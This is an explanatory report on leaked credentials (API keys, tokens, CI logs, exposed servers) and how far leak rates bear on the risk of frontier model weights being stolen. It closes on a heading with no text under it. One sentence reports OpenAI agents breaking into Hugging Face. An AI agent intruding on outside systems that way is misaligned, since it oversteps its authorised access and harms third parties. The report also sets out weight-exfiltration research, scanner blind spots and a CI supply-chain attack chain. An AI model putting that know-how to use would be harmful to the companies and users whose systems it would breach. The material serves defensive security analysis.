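# Credential leakage rates and what they imply for protecting frontier model weights

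## Secrets, model weights and what a leak rate can tell us

In computer security, a secret is a string of characters that lets its holder log in to a system. Secrets include passwords, access tokens, private keys and API keys (strings that programs send to online services to identify which account to charge). Organisations leak many secrets, mostly by accident. Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training, which its developer stores in files. Anyone with a copy of the files and enough computing power can run the model without its developer, so the leading AI companies do not release the weights of their strongest models. Because the files are stored on networked computers, the right leaked secret could give an outsider access to them.

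### Why software runs on secrets

Programs have to log in to other systems just as people do. According to *What Is Secrets Management?*, a page by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, scripts, applications and automation tools use credentials to reach databases and fetch encryption keys. Someone has to store the secret where the program can read it, and the easiest place is the code itself or a configuration file beside it. Many organisations store secrets this way, in plain text, according to the *Secrets Management Cheat Sheet*, a guide for developers.

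From then on the secret is copied along with the code. Developers keep code in repositories, which record each change as a commit and preserve the history. A developer who deletes a password from a file removes it only from the latest version, and anyone who can read the repository can still find it in the history. Revoking the secret, so that the system no longer accepts it, ends the danger. The same guide notes that several services often share one secret, which makes the source of a leak hard to trace. Sharing presumably slows revocation too, since revoking the secret breaks every service that depends on it.

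A long-lived secret works until someone revokes it, while a short-lived one expires within minutes or hours. *What are dynamic secrets, and why do I need them?*, from HashiCorp, which sells software for storing secrets, describes a web server that receives a newly created database password with an expiry date. The application may still write that password to a log by mistake, but an attacker who reads the log after the expiry date can't use it, whereas a static password could still work years later. HashiCorp's example expiry periods run from 24 hours to 30 days, and a month gives an attacker plenty of time. Its guide *Prevent leaked secrets with credential management* also recommends workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity to a cloud provider and receives a temporary token, so there is no permanent key to leak.

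How long a leaked secret works matters as much as how many secrets leak. Suppose a company leaks two secrets a month. If each works for six months before someone revokes it, about twelve will be live at any given time. If each expires after an hour, there will be a live one about 0.3% of the time.

### What weights are, how big they are and where they sit

A language model produces text by performing an enormous number of multiplications, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They are expensive to make but cheap to use. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, which remains a standard reference, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays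 only to run the model.

AI companies that keep their weights closed do not publish file sizes, and outside estimates for the same model can differ several-fold, so open models are a better guide. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights) as 1.56 terabytes of files. That is about four and a half bits per parameter, already a compact format. At sixteen bits, a common choice in training, the same model would fill 5.6 terabytes. A frontier model therefore probably takes up terabytes, but this evidence does not support a more precise estimate. Copying 1.56 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours, whereas a typical API key is short enough to copy by hand.

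AI developers cannot keep model weights offline the way cryptocurrency owners keep their keys in cold wallets. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) explains that customers send requests to servers that hold the weights, and researchers need the weights on the machines where they train the next model. Even if a company encrypts the weights well, it has to decrypt them for use.

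Copies therefore sit in several places. Storage systems hold the files that training runs produce. Training clusters, the large groups of linked computers that researchers work on, load them, as do the inference servers that answer users. These categories overlap. OpenAI, for example, also uses frontier models inside its research clusters. It paused some of that use, namely runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Some copies may also sit on staff machines. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, the co-leader of an industry task force on protecting AI data centres, said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected them to stop.

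### Five steps from a leaked secret to stolen weights

A thief who starts from a leaked secret has to get through the following steps.

1. The secret leaks, for instance in a public repository or the log of an automated build.
2. Someone finds it while it still works.
3. It opens a system that belongs to the AI company or to one of its suppliers.
4. From that system the intruder gets to an identity, meaning a staff account or a program's account, that has permission to read the weights.
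5. The intruder copies the files out before anyone notices and stops it.

Researchers measure leaks by scanning millions of code and data files for strings that look like secrets and, in the better studies, testing whether they still work. The best evidence on whether someone who finds a secret uses it before its owner disables it comes from planted keys, which researchers leak on purpose and which set off an alarm when somebody tries them. Breach statistics and case reports show what happens after someone uses a secret to get into a system. The consequences depend heavily on the kind of secret. CrowdStrike, a security company, notes that a leaked database password can let an attacker take the data in bulk, while a leaked cloud credential can give them control of the systems that run the business.

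Evidence is thinnest on the fourth step, getting from the opened system to the weights. That step depends on how a particular company arranges its permissions, and companies have good reason to keep the details private. Case reports from AI companies help a little, but otherwise the public has to rely on expert judgement, above all RAND's. RAND lists exploiting exposed credentials and expanding illegitimate access as two of 38 attack methods that could contribute to stealing weights, so it too treats getting in and getting further as separate problems.

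Computer scientists have studied how an attacker could copy weights out of a server, mostly by assuming that earlier defenses have already failed. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), the attacker fully controls the inference server and only has to get the files out. The defender benefits because the files are large and the server's normal output is predictable, mostly text. The attacker benefits because customers make so many requests each day that a lot of data leaves the server anyway. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also starts with the attacker in control of the server. A whole model is still harder to move than customer records in that paper, but the attacker can compress the weights first.

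Scans measure the start of the path, and these papers begin near its end. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of completing the path is the product of each step's chance, given that the earlier steps succeeded. A high chance at the first step may or may not shrink to very little by the end, depending on the steps in between, whose chances nobody outside the companies has measured.

Even if theft through leaked secrets were very unlikely, that would not make the weights safe, because some thieves can skip steps. An insider with permission to read the weights needs no leaked secret, and RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. A less secure second copy, such as one on a laptop, would spare a thief who has broken into a system most of the work of reaching the weights.

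### What a company can lose along the way

An intruder can do damage without reaching the weights, and news reports of a "breach" at an AI company often don't make clear what the intruder obtained. Four kinds of loss therefore need separate names.

**Paid use of a model** is the mildest. Whoever holds a stolen API key can run the model at the owner's expense until the owner revokes the key. Outsiders can also gain access to a restricted model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes a small group in a private online forum that reportedly got into Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced a limited release, and kept using it. Nothing in the account suggests that the group had the model's files. A developer can also use access to a stronger model to train its own on the answers, which is called distillation. eSecurity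 Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale.

**Source code** is the software the company uses to train and serve its models. Its theft matters for the weights mainly because code often contains secrets. An intruder with one developer's stolen token can open a repository, find ten more credentials in it and try each of them.

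**Training methods** are the techniques that make a model better or cheaper to build. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. These methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are small enough to give away in conversation. Thiergart puts the smallest at a couple of lines of code, which is too little for any limit on outgoing traffic to catch.

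Theft of the weights is the central concern here. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen weight file is usable at once, whereas a stolen method helps its new owner build one model after another, provided that the owner has the chips and engineers to exploit it. Stolen weights also come without the developer's controls. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that many safeguards reside in the weights themselves, and Thiergart warns that a thief can remove the safety training. A developer can revoke a leaked key within seconds of finding out, but it has no comparable remedy once someone else has copied the weights.

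### What a leak rate measures

A leak rate is the number of leaked secrets, or of places that contain one, divided by some total. The choice of total can change the rate greatly. Suppose a scan of a company's 1,000 repositories and 500,000 commits finds 50 secrets, each from a different commit, all in the same five repositories. One commit in 10,000 leaked a secret, and one repository in 200 contains at least one. A survey that counts companies would record only that this one leaked secrets, so if every company surveyed were like it, the reported rate would be 100%.

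All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. An engineering manager can use the rate per commit to judge how careful the developers are. If the company doubles its output of code at the same level of care, that rate stays flat while the number of leaked secrets doubles. An attacker who has already picked a target cares only whether the company has leaked at least one live secret worth having, and large companies are more likely to have done so simply because they are large.

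The numerator of a leak rate needs as much attention as the denominator. Some studies count every string that looks like a secret, including test values and revoked keys, while others count only live secrets. If a developer pastes one key into twenty files, it may count once or twenty times. Even a perfect count gives equal weight to the password for a forgotten test database and a cloud administrator's credential.

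### Do ordinary leaks say anything about closely guarded files?

Published leak rates may not tell us much about frontier model weights. Almost all of the rates describe ordinary software, including hobby projects, public repositories and businesses of every sort, whereas a frontier model's weights are a few files whose owner knows how valuable they are.

Company publications give the doubt some support. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a system in which several people must approve access to storage that holds weights, the permission expires after a set period, and research machines can send data only to listed internet addresses. A thief with a developer's forgotten key would still have to get past these controls.

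People who build frontier models write code with much the same tools as other developers, and OpenAI counts credentials to its research systems among an attacker's possible targets. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research nonprofit Palisade Research, argued in 2024 that *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that security varies across the industry and may not withstand sophisticated attackers. RAND adds that US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft all suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. These are reasons to worry about security at AI companies in general, but none of them shows that a leaked credential would lead to the weights.

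The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time permanently leaked, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Both statements can be true if leaks are counted separately from thefts. But RAND also warns that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, so the absence of publicly confirmed thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe.

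The disagreement is mostly about the fourth step. If almost no ordinary secrets lead to an account that can read the weights, doubling the general leak rate would barely change the risk to the weights. If a fair number do, because permissions are loose or old accounts kept their access, each additional leak adds meaningfully to that risk. An AI company could work out which is true from its own access records, but outsiders can't, so much of the argument relies on scans of other people's code.

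## How often secrets appear in public code and data

Searching public code for secrets is cheap. Marshall's *Scanning 5.6 million public GitLab repositories for secrets* describes checking every public repository on GitLab, a site where developers store and share code, in about a day for roughly $770. The scanning software is free and anyone can access the repositories, so a thief could do the same. Deciding which of the flagged strings are really secrets is harder. Published leak rates for code repositories differ by a factor of about twenty, and much of that gap comes from differences in how researchers made that decision.

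### How scanners work

Many services issue keys in a fixed format. For example, an Amazon cloud access key ID starts with AKIA, followed by sixteen capital letters or digits. Scanners start by checking text against these formats, which they store as rules called regular expressions, and flag any matches.

Scanners that search for secrets by their format are more accurate when the format is unusual. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) ran the scanner TruffleHog over about ten million websites and tested whether the strings it flagged worked. Tokens for the messaging service Telegram consist of a number, a colon and a long string, a format that little other text shares, and 186 of the 219 candidates were live. For GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, TruffleHog accepted any run of 40 hexadecimal characters. Web pages contain many of these, mostly session identifiers and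 file fingerprints, and 119 of the 1.9 million flagged strings were live GitHub tokens.

Patterns also miss real keys. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated keys from scanners' own rules and put them into ordinary-looking lines of code. A scanner Mishra wrote recognised nearly all of them in ten kinds of surroundings but only 52% when the key ended in a hyphen. Some of its rules required a "word boundary" after the key, a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character. There is no such point between a hyphen and a quotation mark. For one common token format, Mishra calculates that this would make the scanner miss one real token in 64. The widely used scanner Gitleaks had a different flaw. It allowed only a fixed list of characters after a key, which affected six of the nine key types it could detect. Such errors are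 hard to notice because a scan's output doesn't include the keys it missed.

Passwords have no fixed form, so scanners look for randomness instead. They usually measure it by Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. A string of identical characters scores zero, and one with many different characters in even proportions scores high. But the formula ignores the order of the characters. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compares "ThisIsAReallyLongString", which scores about 4.1 bits per character, with a 47-character jumble of digits and letters that scores practically the same. Scanners therefore also check the context, such as whether the string follows a name like "api_key". But one scanner in the study accepted any name ending in "key" or "token", and so wrongly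 flagged the placeholder "testkey".

Basak and colleagues measured these errors by running nine scanners over 818 repositories. They checked the results against *SecretBench* (Basak, Neil and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 97,479 flagged strings inspected by hand, of which 15,084 were true secrets. No scanner did well on both precision (the share of its alerts that are real) and recall (the share of real secrets it finds). GitHub's own scanner had the best precision, 75%, but found only 36% of the distinct secrets. Gitleaks found 88% of them, but more than half of its alerts were false. Five of the nine scanners had a precision below 7%.

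The answer key contains only strings that TruffleHog or Gitleaks found, so it omits any secret that both missed. This inflates the measured recall of those two scanners. The comparison also scored real secrets as false alarms when only other scanners found them.

The last step is a login test. The scanner sends the string to the service in a harmless request. For an Amazon key, the request simply asks which account the key belongs to. If the service accepts it, the secret is live. This nearly eliminates false alarms, but it causes undercounting:

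- Someone has to write a test for each service, and a private key does not reveal which server accepts it. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the annual report of a company that sells scanning software, 46% of the secrets that it rated critical had no login test.
- Services can block the tester. Demir and colleagues suspect that three companies did this to them during a later round of checks.
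- The result describes one moment. A key that its owner revoked yesterday counts as dead, even if a thief used it last week.

Some researchers refuse to run login tests at all, because it means using someone else's credential without permission.

### The first large count

*How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) was the first large-scale study of leaked secrets on GitHub. For nearly six months, from October 2017 to April 2018, the researchers queried GitHub's search function every half hour for newly published files. They also scanned a snapshot of 3.4 million repositories with open-source licences.

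To limit false alarms, the researchers searched only for 15 kinds of API key and four kinds of private key with distinctive forms, and left out passwords. They then discarded any candidate whose entropy was far from the average for its type, or that contained an English word of five letters or more or a sequence such as AAAA or ABCD. These filters removed about 1% of the matches, leaving 201,642 distinct secrets in more than 100,000 repositories. On the median day, the search found 1,793 distinct candidates.

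The researchers examined the code around 240 candidate secrets to judge whether each was a real leak that put its owner at risk. From this they estimated that 89% of all the secrets were sensitive. The sample contained only Amazon keys and RSA private keys. Amazon keys made up about 2% of the distinct secrets but were used to represent every kind of API key, including the Google API keys that made up 42%. The 89% estimate is too high if Google keys are more often harmless than Amazon keys.

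The study's other results are more reliable. Some services split a credential into two parts, only one of which has a recognisable form. In the newly published files, the other part was within five lines of it at least 80% of the time. About 6% of the secrets were no longer visible within an hour of discovery, presumably because someone noticed the mistake, but 81% were still there after 16 days. None of the owners who deleted a secret but kept the repository also removed the secret from its history.

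Meli and colleagues also compared the leaking repositories with about 100,000 random ones and found little difference in the developers' experience and activity. Leaks were not mainly a beginner's mistake, so an AI company can't assume that hiring experienced engineers will prevent them. The researchers found what they believed were Amazon credentials for a website used by millions of American college applicants.

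### GitGuardian's count of public GitHub

GitGuardian monitors public commits on GitHub and publishes a count of exposed secrets each year. In 2025 it found 28.65 million new secrets in 1.94 billion commits, 34% more secrets than in 2024. But the number of commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The rise in secrets seems to come from developers publishing far more code, not from greater carelessness. GitGuardian partly credits the lower rate to GitHub's push protection, which blocks some common kinds of key before they become public. Among the repositories GitGuardian monitored, 5.6% of public ones and about a third of private ones contained at least one secret.

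GitGuardian also states that 1.5% of public commits contained a secret, and SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) repeats the figure. The 1.5% looks like the number of secrets per commit, because dividing 28.65 million secrets by 1.94 billion commits gives 1.48%. A chart in GitGuardian's summary supports this reading, since it labels the rate over time as secrets per 1,000 commits. One commit can add several secrets, so the share of commits that leaked anything could be lower. If the average leaking commit added two secrets, that share would be only about 0.74%.

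The yearly totals also depend heavily on when GitGuardian counted, even though the underlying leaks are the same. It originally reported more than six million secrets for 2021 and more than ten million for 2022, a rise of 67%. After changing its detectors and filters and reprocessing the old commits, it now puts the totals at 11 million and 14 million, a rise of roughly a quarter. GitGuardian was right to reprocess the data, since otherwise the trend would partly measure improvements in its own detection.

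Independent checks have found GitGuardian's scanner less accurate than the company's own tests suggest. The company says that internal tests of its machine-learning filter show precision of about 99% or better. In the 2023 comparison by Basak and colleagues, its scanner ggshield had a precision of 19% and a recall of 46%. Both results may be right, because the filter is newer than that test and the test's answer key probably made the 19% too low. Still, the largest counts come from companies that sell scanners and benefit when leaks look common, including GitGuardian and Truffle Security, which develops TruffleHog. This problem affects counts of live secrets less, because the service that issued a key determines whether it works.

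GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024, including 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Most of these secrets probably belong to customers rather than to the AI companies, and would let a thief use a model at the customer's expense but not obtain its weights.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data, has created a new place for secrets to leak. Developers list the tools in a configuration file, and popular setup guides show them how to paste keys straight into it. GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in these files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) were live when it checked. If the same share of all 28.65 million secrets were live, that would be about 2.5 million, but MCP files may not be typical.

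Existing credential scanners were designed to search code, so they miss some new leaks from *skills*, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do. According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), these leaks can occur when a skill includes credentials in its plain-language instructions or prints them as output that then enters the model's context.

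### Do AI coding tools leak more?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can be listed as a co-author of the commits it helps write. GitGuardian used that label to compare these commits with all public commits in 2025. It reports a leak rate of 3.2% for commits co-written with Claude Code, against 1.5% overall. The co-written commits made up 0.4% of commits and 0.9% of leaks.

The Claude Code rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, but by December it had fallen to 13 per 1,000, which matched the human rate. GitGuardian links the improvement to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September. That release can't explain the start of the decline, since the rate peaked in August. The users also changed. Claude Code commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so most of the people behind the December figure were probably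 not using the tool in the spring.

The yearly and monthly figures also conflict. The yearly rate of 3.2% is 32 per 1,000, which is higher than the rate in any month, so GitGuardian must have counted or filtered the two series differently. The yearly figure agrees with the shares of commits and leaks, but any error could still be in either series. The claim that Claude Code doubled the leak rate in 2025 is therefore less certain than the headline suggests.

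Even a true doubling would not show that Claude Code was more prone to leaking secrets than people writing similar code. From April onward, its commits contained about twice as many lines as human ones, so the rate per line may have been much the same. Early adopters may also have been building small AI applications that need many API keys. The "human" commits also include an unknown amount of unlabelled AI work. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found that only 2.93% of commits in the year to July 2026 declared any AI involvement, across 5,682 repositories behind widely used software packages, although the monthly share had reached 5.32% by the end.

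### GitLab, training data and web pages

Marshall's scan of GitLab, which counted only live secrets, found 17,430 in 5.6 million repositories. An earlier scan of Bitbucket found 6,212 in 2.6 million. Marshall also noticed that developers tend to leak a platform's keys on the platform itself. The scans found 406 live GitLab keys on GitLab and only 16 on Bitbucket. A scan of one site can therefore badly underestimate how often a particular kind of key leaks.

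Secrets also end up in the data used to train AI models. Truffle Security scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, 187 million files in all, and found 221,303 distinct live secrets in 6,003 datasets (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*). Many of these must have leaked elsewhere first, since people build such datasets by copying web pages, code and conversations. In one case, someone at a Brazilian lending company pasted code containing an Amazon key into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in a public dataset of chatbot conversations, which other users copied about 18 times.

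The serious finds on Hugging Face included 8,557 keys for Google cloud projects and 223 GitHub tokens that could change every repository their owners could write to. Another 237 tokens could write to Hugging Face itself. The platform stores model files, so a thief might use such a token to replace someone's model or copy a private one. Ayrey does not report what the owners of these tokens kept there.

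*Research finds 12,000 live API keys and passwords in DeepSeek's training data* describes an earlier scan by Truffle Security of a public web archive covering 47.5 million hosts. Demir and colleagues criticise the scan for missing keys that arrive later with scripts, because the archive stores each page only as the server first sends it. They also say the scan probably overstated the danger because it included keys that are safe to publish.

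The web-page study used recordings of complete page loads from September 2025, which include every script the browser fetched. It tested keys for 14 services, such as cloud providers and payment companies, where a stolen key would do real harm. Of about two million candidates, 1,748 were live, and these appeared on 9,804 websites. A script from a single outside company put the same key on thousands of sites. Scripts held 84% of the exposures, and 62% of those were in bundles, which are files that developers' tools assemble when preparing a site for release. A scan of the source code would miss a key that enters at that stage, so the web-page study and the repository scans largely count different leaks.

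The table below divides each result by what the researchers searched.

| Scan | Searched | Counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meli and colleagues, 2018 snapshot | 3.4 million GitHub repositories | Strings matching 19 key formats | 1.5% of repositories |
| GitGuardian, 2025 | Public GitHub repositories | All kinds of secret, live or not | 5.6% of repositories |
| Marshall, GitLab | 5.6 million repositories | Live secrets | At most 0.31% of repositories |
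| Marshall, Bitbucket | 2.6 million repositories | Live secrets | At most 0.24% of repositories |
| Ayrey, Hugging Face | 187 million files | Distinct live secrets | One per 845 files |
| Demir and colleagues, web pages | 9.3 million domains | Live keys for 14 services | 0.06% of domains |

GitGuardian's 5.6% for GitHub covers passwords and many more kinds of key than the earlier 1.5%, so the difference does not show that leaks became almost four times as common. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025 alone. The GitLab figure is lower still, mainly because it counts only secrets confirmed to work. It is an upper limit on the share of repositories with a live secret, because some contain more than one.

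### Whose secret, how important, and did anyone use it?

A commit shows who published a secret, but the secret may belong to someone else. Marshall found a token for the messaging service Slack that someone had committed from a personal Hotmail address. The token belonged to a company, which paid a $2,100 reward for the report. Contractors make ownership harder to trace because they hold credentials for many clients. An AI company that searches only its own public repositories will therefore miss some of its leaks, and outsiders can't reliably estimate the leak rate for any one company. Ayrey's finds included a highly privileged token belonging to a researcher at an AI lab, but Ayrey withheld the lab's name.

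Live secrets vary enormously in importance. Demir and colleagues checked what the 119 live GitHub tokens from their web-page scan could open, and found that together they gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. Some tokens opened nothing, while one opened 3,496 repositories. The databases in the Hugging Face scan were also uneven. The names of many suggested tutorials and side projects, and the median MongoDB database held 2.8 megabytes, but the largest held 617.7 gigabytes. An average is a poor summary of such uneven data. For protecting model weights, the few most powerful secrets matter far more than the total number, and a scanner can't identify them without logging in and looking around. Most researchers don't go that far. Truffle Security, for example, checked the size of the databases but did not read their contents.

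Scans also can't show whether anyone has used a secret. A live key may have sat unnoticed for years, or a thief may be using it quietly. If a key is dead, its owner may have revoked it as a routine precaution or because somebody had already abused it. The key's owner and the service that issued it hold the login records that could settle the question, but they don't normally publish them.

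## Secrets in private repositories, build systems and developers' machines

An intruder who enters a company's network with a stolen account can find secrets that never leaked publicly, in whatever private code, chat messages, build servers and laptops the account can access. An AI company keeps its weights and training code on private systems, so these secrets largely determine how far a small break-in can spread. Because outsiders can't scan private systems at will, the evidence comes from security vendors' customers, servers left open by mistake, and data that attackers stole and then published.

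### Private code and chat

GitGuardian found a secret in 32.2% of internal repositories in 2025, nearly six times the 5.6% share for public ones. The company thinks developers take less care when they expect only colleagues to see the code. An intruder can usually read more than one repository. If each had an independent 32.2% chance of holding a secret, ten repositories would have a 98% chance of containing at least one. Secrets probably cluster in certain projects, which would lower that chance.

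The internal figure presumably comes from companies that use GitGuardian's product, and GitGuardian does not explain which of their repositories it counted. Some companies buy a scanner because they have already had a leak, and others because they take security seriously, so the customers could be worse or better than average. The sixfold gap probably also overstates the difference in care. Many public repositories are small personal projects that don't connect to any other service, whereas a company's repository often runs a service and has years of history that could contain a secret. *Secrets At Sea* (Ferry and Valadon, 2025), by two GitGuardian researchers, had earlier reported 35% for internal repositories and 5% for public ones. The gap therefore looks stable, but both pairs of figures come from the same company.

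Like these customers, a frontier AI company employs many engineers and connects to many outside services, though it may block secrets more strictly than most. A third of repositories is a reasonable starting guess for a company that has never cleaned up its code, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how well that guess fits them.

Of the leaks that GitGuardian recorded inside organisations in 2025, 68% appeared only in code, 28% only in other tools such as Slack (chat), Jira (task tracking) and Confluence (shared documents), and 4% in both. A company that scans only its code would therefore miss more than a quarter of them. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the leaks outside code as critical, against 43.7% of those in code. GitGuardian attributes the difference to staff pasting keys into chat in a hurry while fixing an outage, and to nobody reviewing chat messages as they would code changes.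 But its risk score depends partly on where a secret appears, so part of the gap may come from the scoring.

An intruder with one employee's chat account can often search messages from many teams, whereas companies tend to grant access to code one repository at a time.

A theft from the software company Red Hat shows how much a private server can hold. In October 2025, according to GitGuardian, a criminal group took 570 gigabytes from 28,000 repositories on a server that Red Hat's consultants used. The files included reports on customers' systems, which contained API keys, database passwords and network settings. The theft affected about 800 organisations, and the thieves claimed to have used the stolen secrets to get into customers' systems.

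### Servers left open to the web

Some servers meant to be private are accidentally open to the public. Ferry and Valadon looked for exposed self-hosted GitLab servers, which hold code that an organisation keeps on its own machines, and exposed Docker registries, which store images (files that pack a program together with everything it needs to run). They searched for likely servers in Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and in public records of web certificates. They then checked which servers would list their contents without a password, downloaded what they could and scanned it. They found 80,000 secrets across the two kinds of server, about 10,000 of them live.

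| | GitLab servers | Docker registries |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 67,000 repositories | 225,000 images |
| Share holding at least one secret | 12% | 18% |
| Secrets found | 57,000 | 23,000 |
| Live share of all secrets | 12% | 15% |
| Live share of cloud keys | 47% | 60% |
| Live share of keys to code-hosting services | 2% | 40% |
| Live share of database and storage passwords | 4% | 32% |

In every category, secrets in images were more often live than those in repositories. An image is usually what an organisation runs, so its keys have to work, whereas a repository also keeps old keys and test values. Open images also gave access to private repositories, where the researchers found more secrets.

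Both totals are probably too low. To limit the download, the researchers took only the five newest versions of each image and skipped its largest layers. Their login test also failed for about 80% of database passwords, because the databases were on internal networks they could not reach. These passwords are listed as dead in the table, but someone already inside the network might be able to log in with them. Any count of live secrets made from outside therefore has a serious gap as a measure of how far an intruder could spread.

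The sample leans towards careless owners, since each had left a server open, though some surely meant to publish their code. The owners included universities, game studios, consulting firms and public bodies. The 12% for GitLab repositories falls between GitGuardian's rates for public and internal code, as one would expect from a mixture of the two. GitGuardian describes the leak rate on these servers as three to four times that of public GitHub, but 12% and 18% are only about two and three times public GitHub's 5.6%.

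About 18% of the Docker registries went offline within weeks of the scan, but most of the secrets still worked.

### How build systems print secrets

A CI system copies a project's code onto a machine, the runner, where it tests and builds the code and often publishes the result. Publishing requires secrets, such as the password to a package registry. The system usually passes them to the job as environment variables, which are named values that any program in the job can read. Everything the job prints goes into a log, so a developer who prints all the variables while debugging also writes the secrets to the log.

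CI systems try to keep secrets out of logs by masking them with a placeholder, but masking is easy to defeat by accident. Aqua Security's *Public Travis CI Logs (Still) Expose Users to Cyber Attacks* describes logs from Travis CI, which let anyone read its free users' logs. The service often masked values named "github_token" but missed about 20 variations of that name. Rahal (2023), in *Does Travis CI leak secrets in 2023?*, traced most of the remaining leaks to users who had apparently switched masking off. Others involved secrets inside larger blocks of structured text.

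Travis CI numbered its CI logs in sequence, so researchers could download them by number. In 2022 Aqua Security requested about 8 million logs, chosen at random from some 770 million numbers going back to 2013. About 42% of requests returned a log, which would be roughly 3.4 million logs, and these contained some 73,000 secrets. Aqua Security did not test most of the secrets, but some of the services that had issued them found at least half of theirs still valid.

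Travis CI then began deleting logs after a year and scanning new ones for secrets. In 2023 Rahal, working with Truffle Security, downloaded all 4.7 million logs that were still public and counted only live secrets. There were 80, spread over 6,690 logs because the same projects printed the same keys repeatedly. Rahal concluded that Travis CI had almost eliminated leaks.

The size of the fall from 73,000 to 80 is unknown, because it is unclear how many of the 73,000 were different secrets and how many were live. Each live secret in Rahal's data appeared in about 84 logs. If Aqua Security's secrets repeated as often, the 73,000 would include only about 870 different ones. Aqua Security thought it safe to assume that at least 10% to 20% of the GitHub tokens were live, and 10% of 870 is 87, about what Rahal found in a somewhat larger set of logs. If instead all 73,000 were different and half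 were live, the rate fell several hundredfold. A large fall is more likely than a small one, because Aqua Security cleaned its data before counting, which may have removed repeats.

Both counts cover public logs. Most companies' logs are private, but an intruder with a developer's account can often read them, and companies have less reason to remove secrets from logs they believe only their own staff will see.

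### An attack through a shared build step

Malicious code can also expose secrets in a CI job, including ones that no developer would have printed. GitHub's CI service lets developers publish ready-made steps, or *actions*, for others to use in their jobs. In March 2025, an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files a proposed change touches. More than 23,000 repositories used it at the time, according to *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025), a report by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42.

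The attacker reached tj-actions/changed-files through a series of stolen tokens. With the first, the attacker hid code in another project's action, reviewdog/action-setup. The tj-actions project used that action indirectly in its own CI jobs, which ran the code and exposed a token belonging to the project's automated account. The attacker used that token to change tj-actions/changed-files. The attacker first targeted Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and obtained a token that could write to one of its public repositories, but could not use Coinbase's secrets or publish its packages. Less than two hours later, the attacker extended the attack to everyone who used the action.

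Most users had referred to the action by a tag, a version label that the owner can move to different code. The attacker moved all the tags to a malicious commit, but jobs that named an exact commit by its fingerprint were safe. The malicious code searched the runner's memory for secrets, encoded them twice and printed them in the log. The encoding prevented the log's masking from hiding them, and anyone could read the log if the repository was public.

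Far fewer repositories leaked secrets than used the action. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports that the security company Endor Labs found 5,416 repositories that referred to the action. Only 614 of them ran it during the attack, and 218 printed secrets. The 218 are 4% of the repositories counted and less than 1% of the 23,000. Some of the others had named an exact commit, and some had run the action before the attacker moved the tags.

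In its own count, GitGuardian (2025) used code changes from the previous six months and found 14,000 repositories that mentioned the action. It identified 1,104 runs during the attack, of which 276 showed signs of the malicious code. The owners of 256 runs had already deleted the logs, so the true number may be higher. The remaining logs held 603 secrets, of which 466 (77%) were temporary tokens that GitHub creates for a single job. Only about six of the 603 secrets (1%) still worked when GitGuardian tested them.

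The damage was small partly because the attacker printed the secrets to logs instead of sending them somewhere. Anyone who wanted to use them had to find the right logs and decode the text, and by then most of the temporary tokens had expired. Build artifacts, the files that CI jobs save for later use, can also contain secrets. Unit 42 downloaded artifacts from popular open-source projects and found working tokens for cloud services in some of them. GitHub stores artifacts for up to 90 days, and anyone can download those from open-source projects.

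### A worm's haul as an accidental sample

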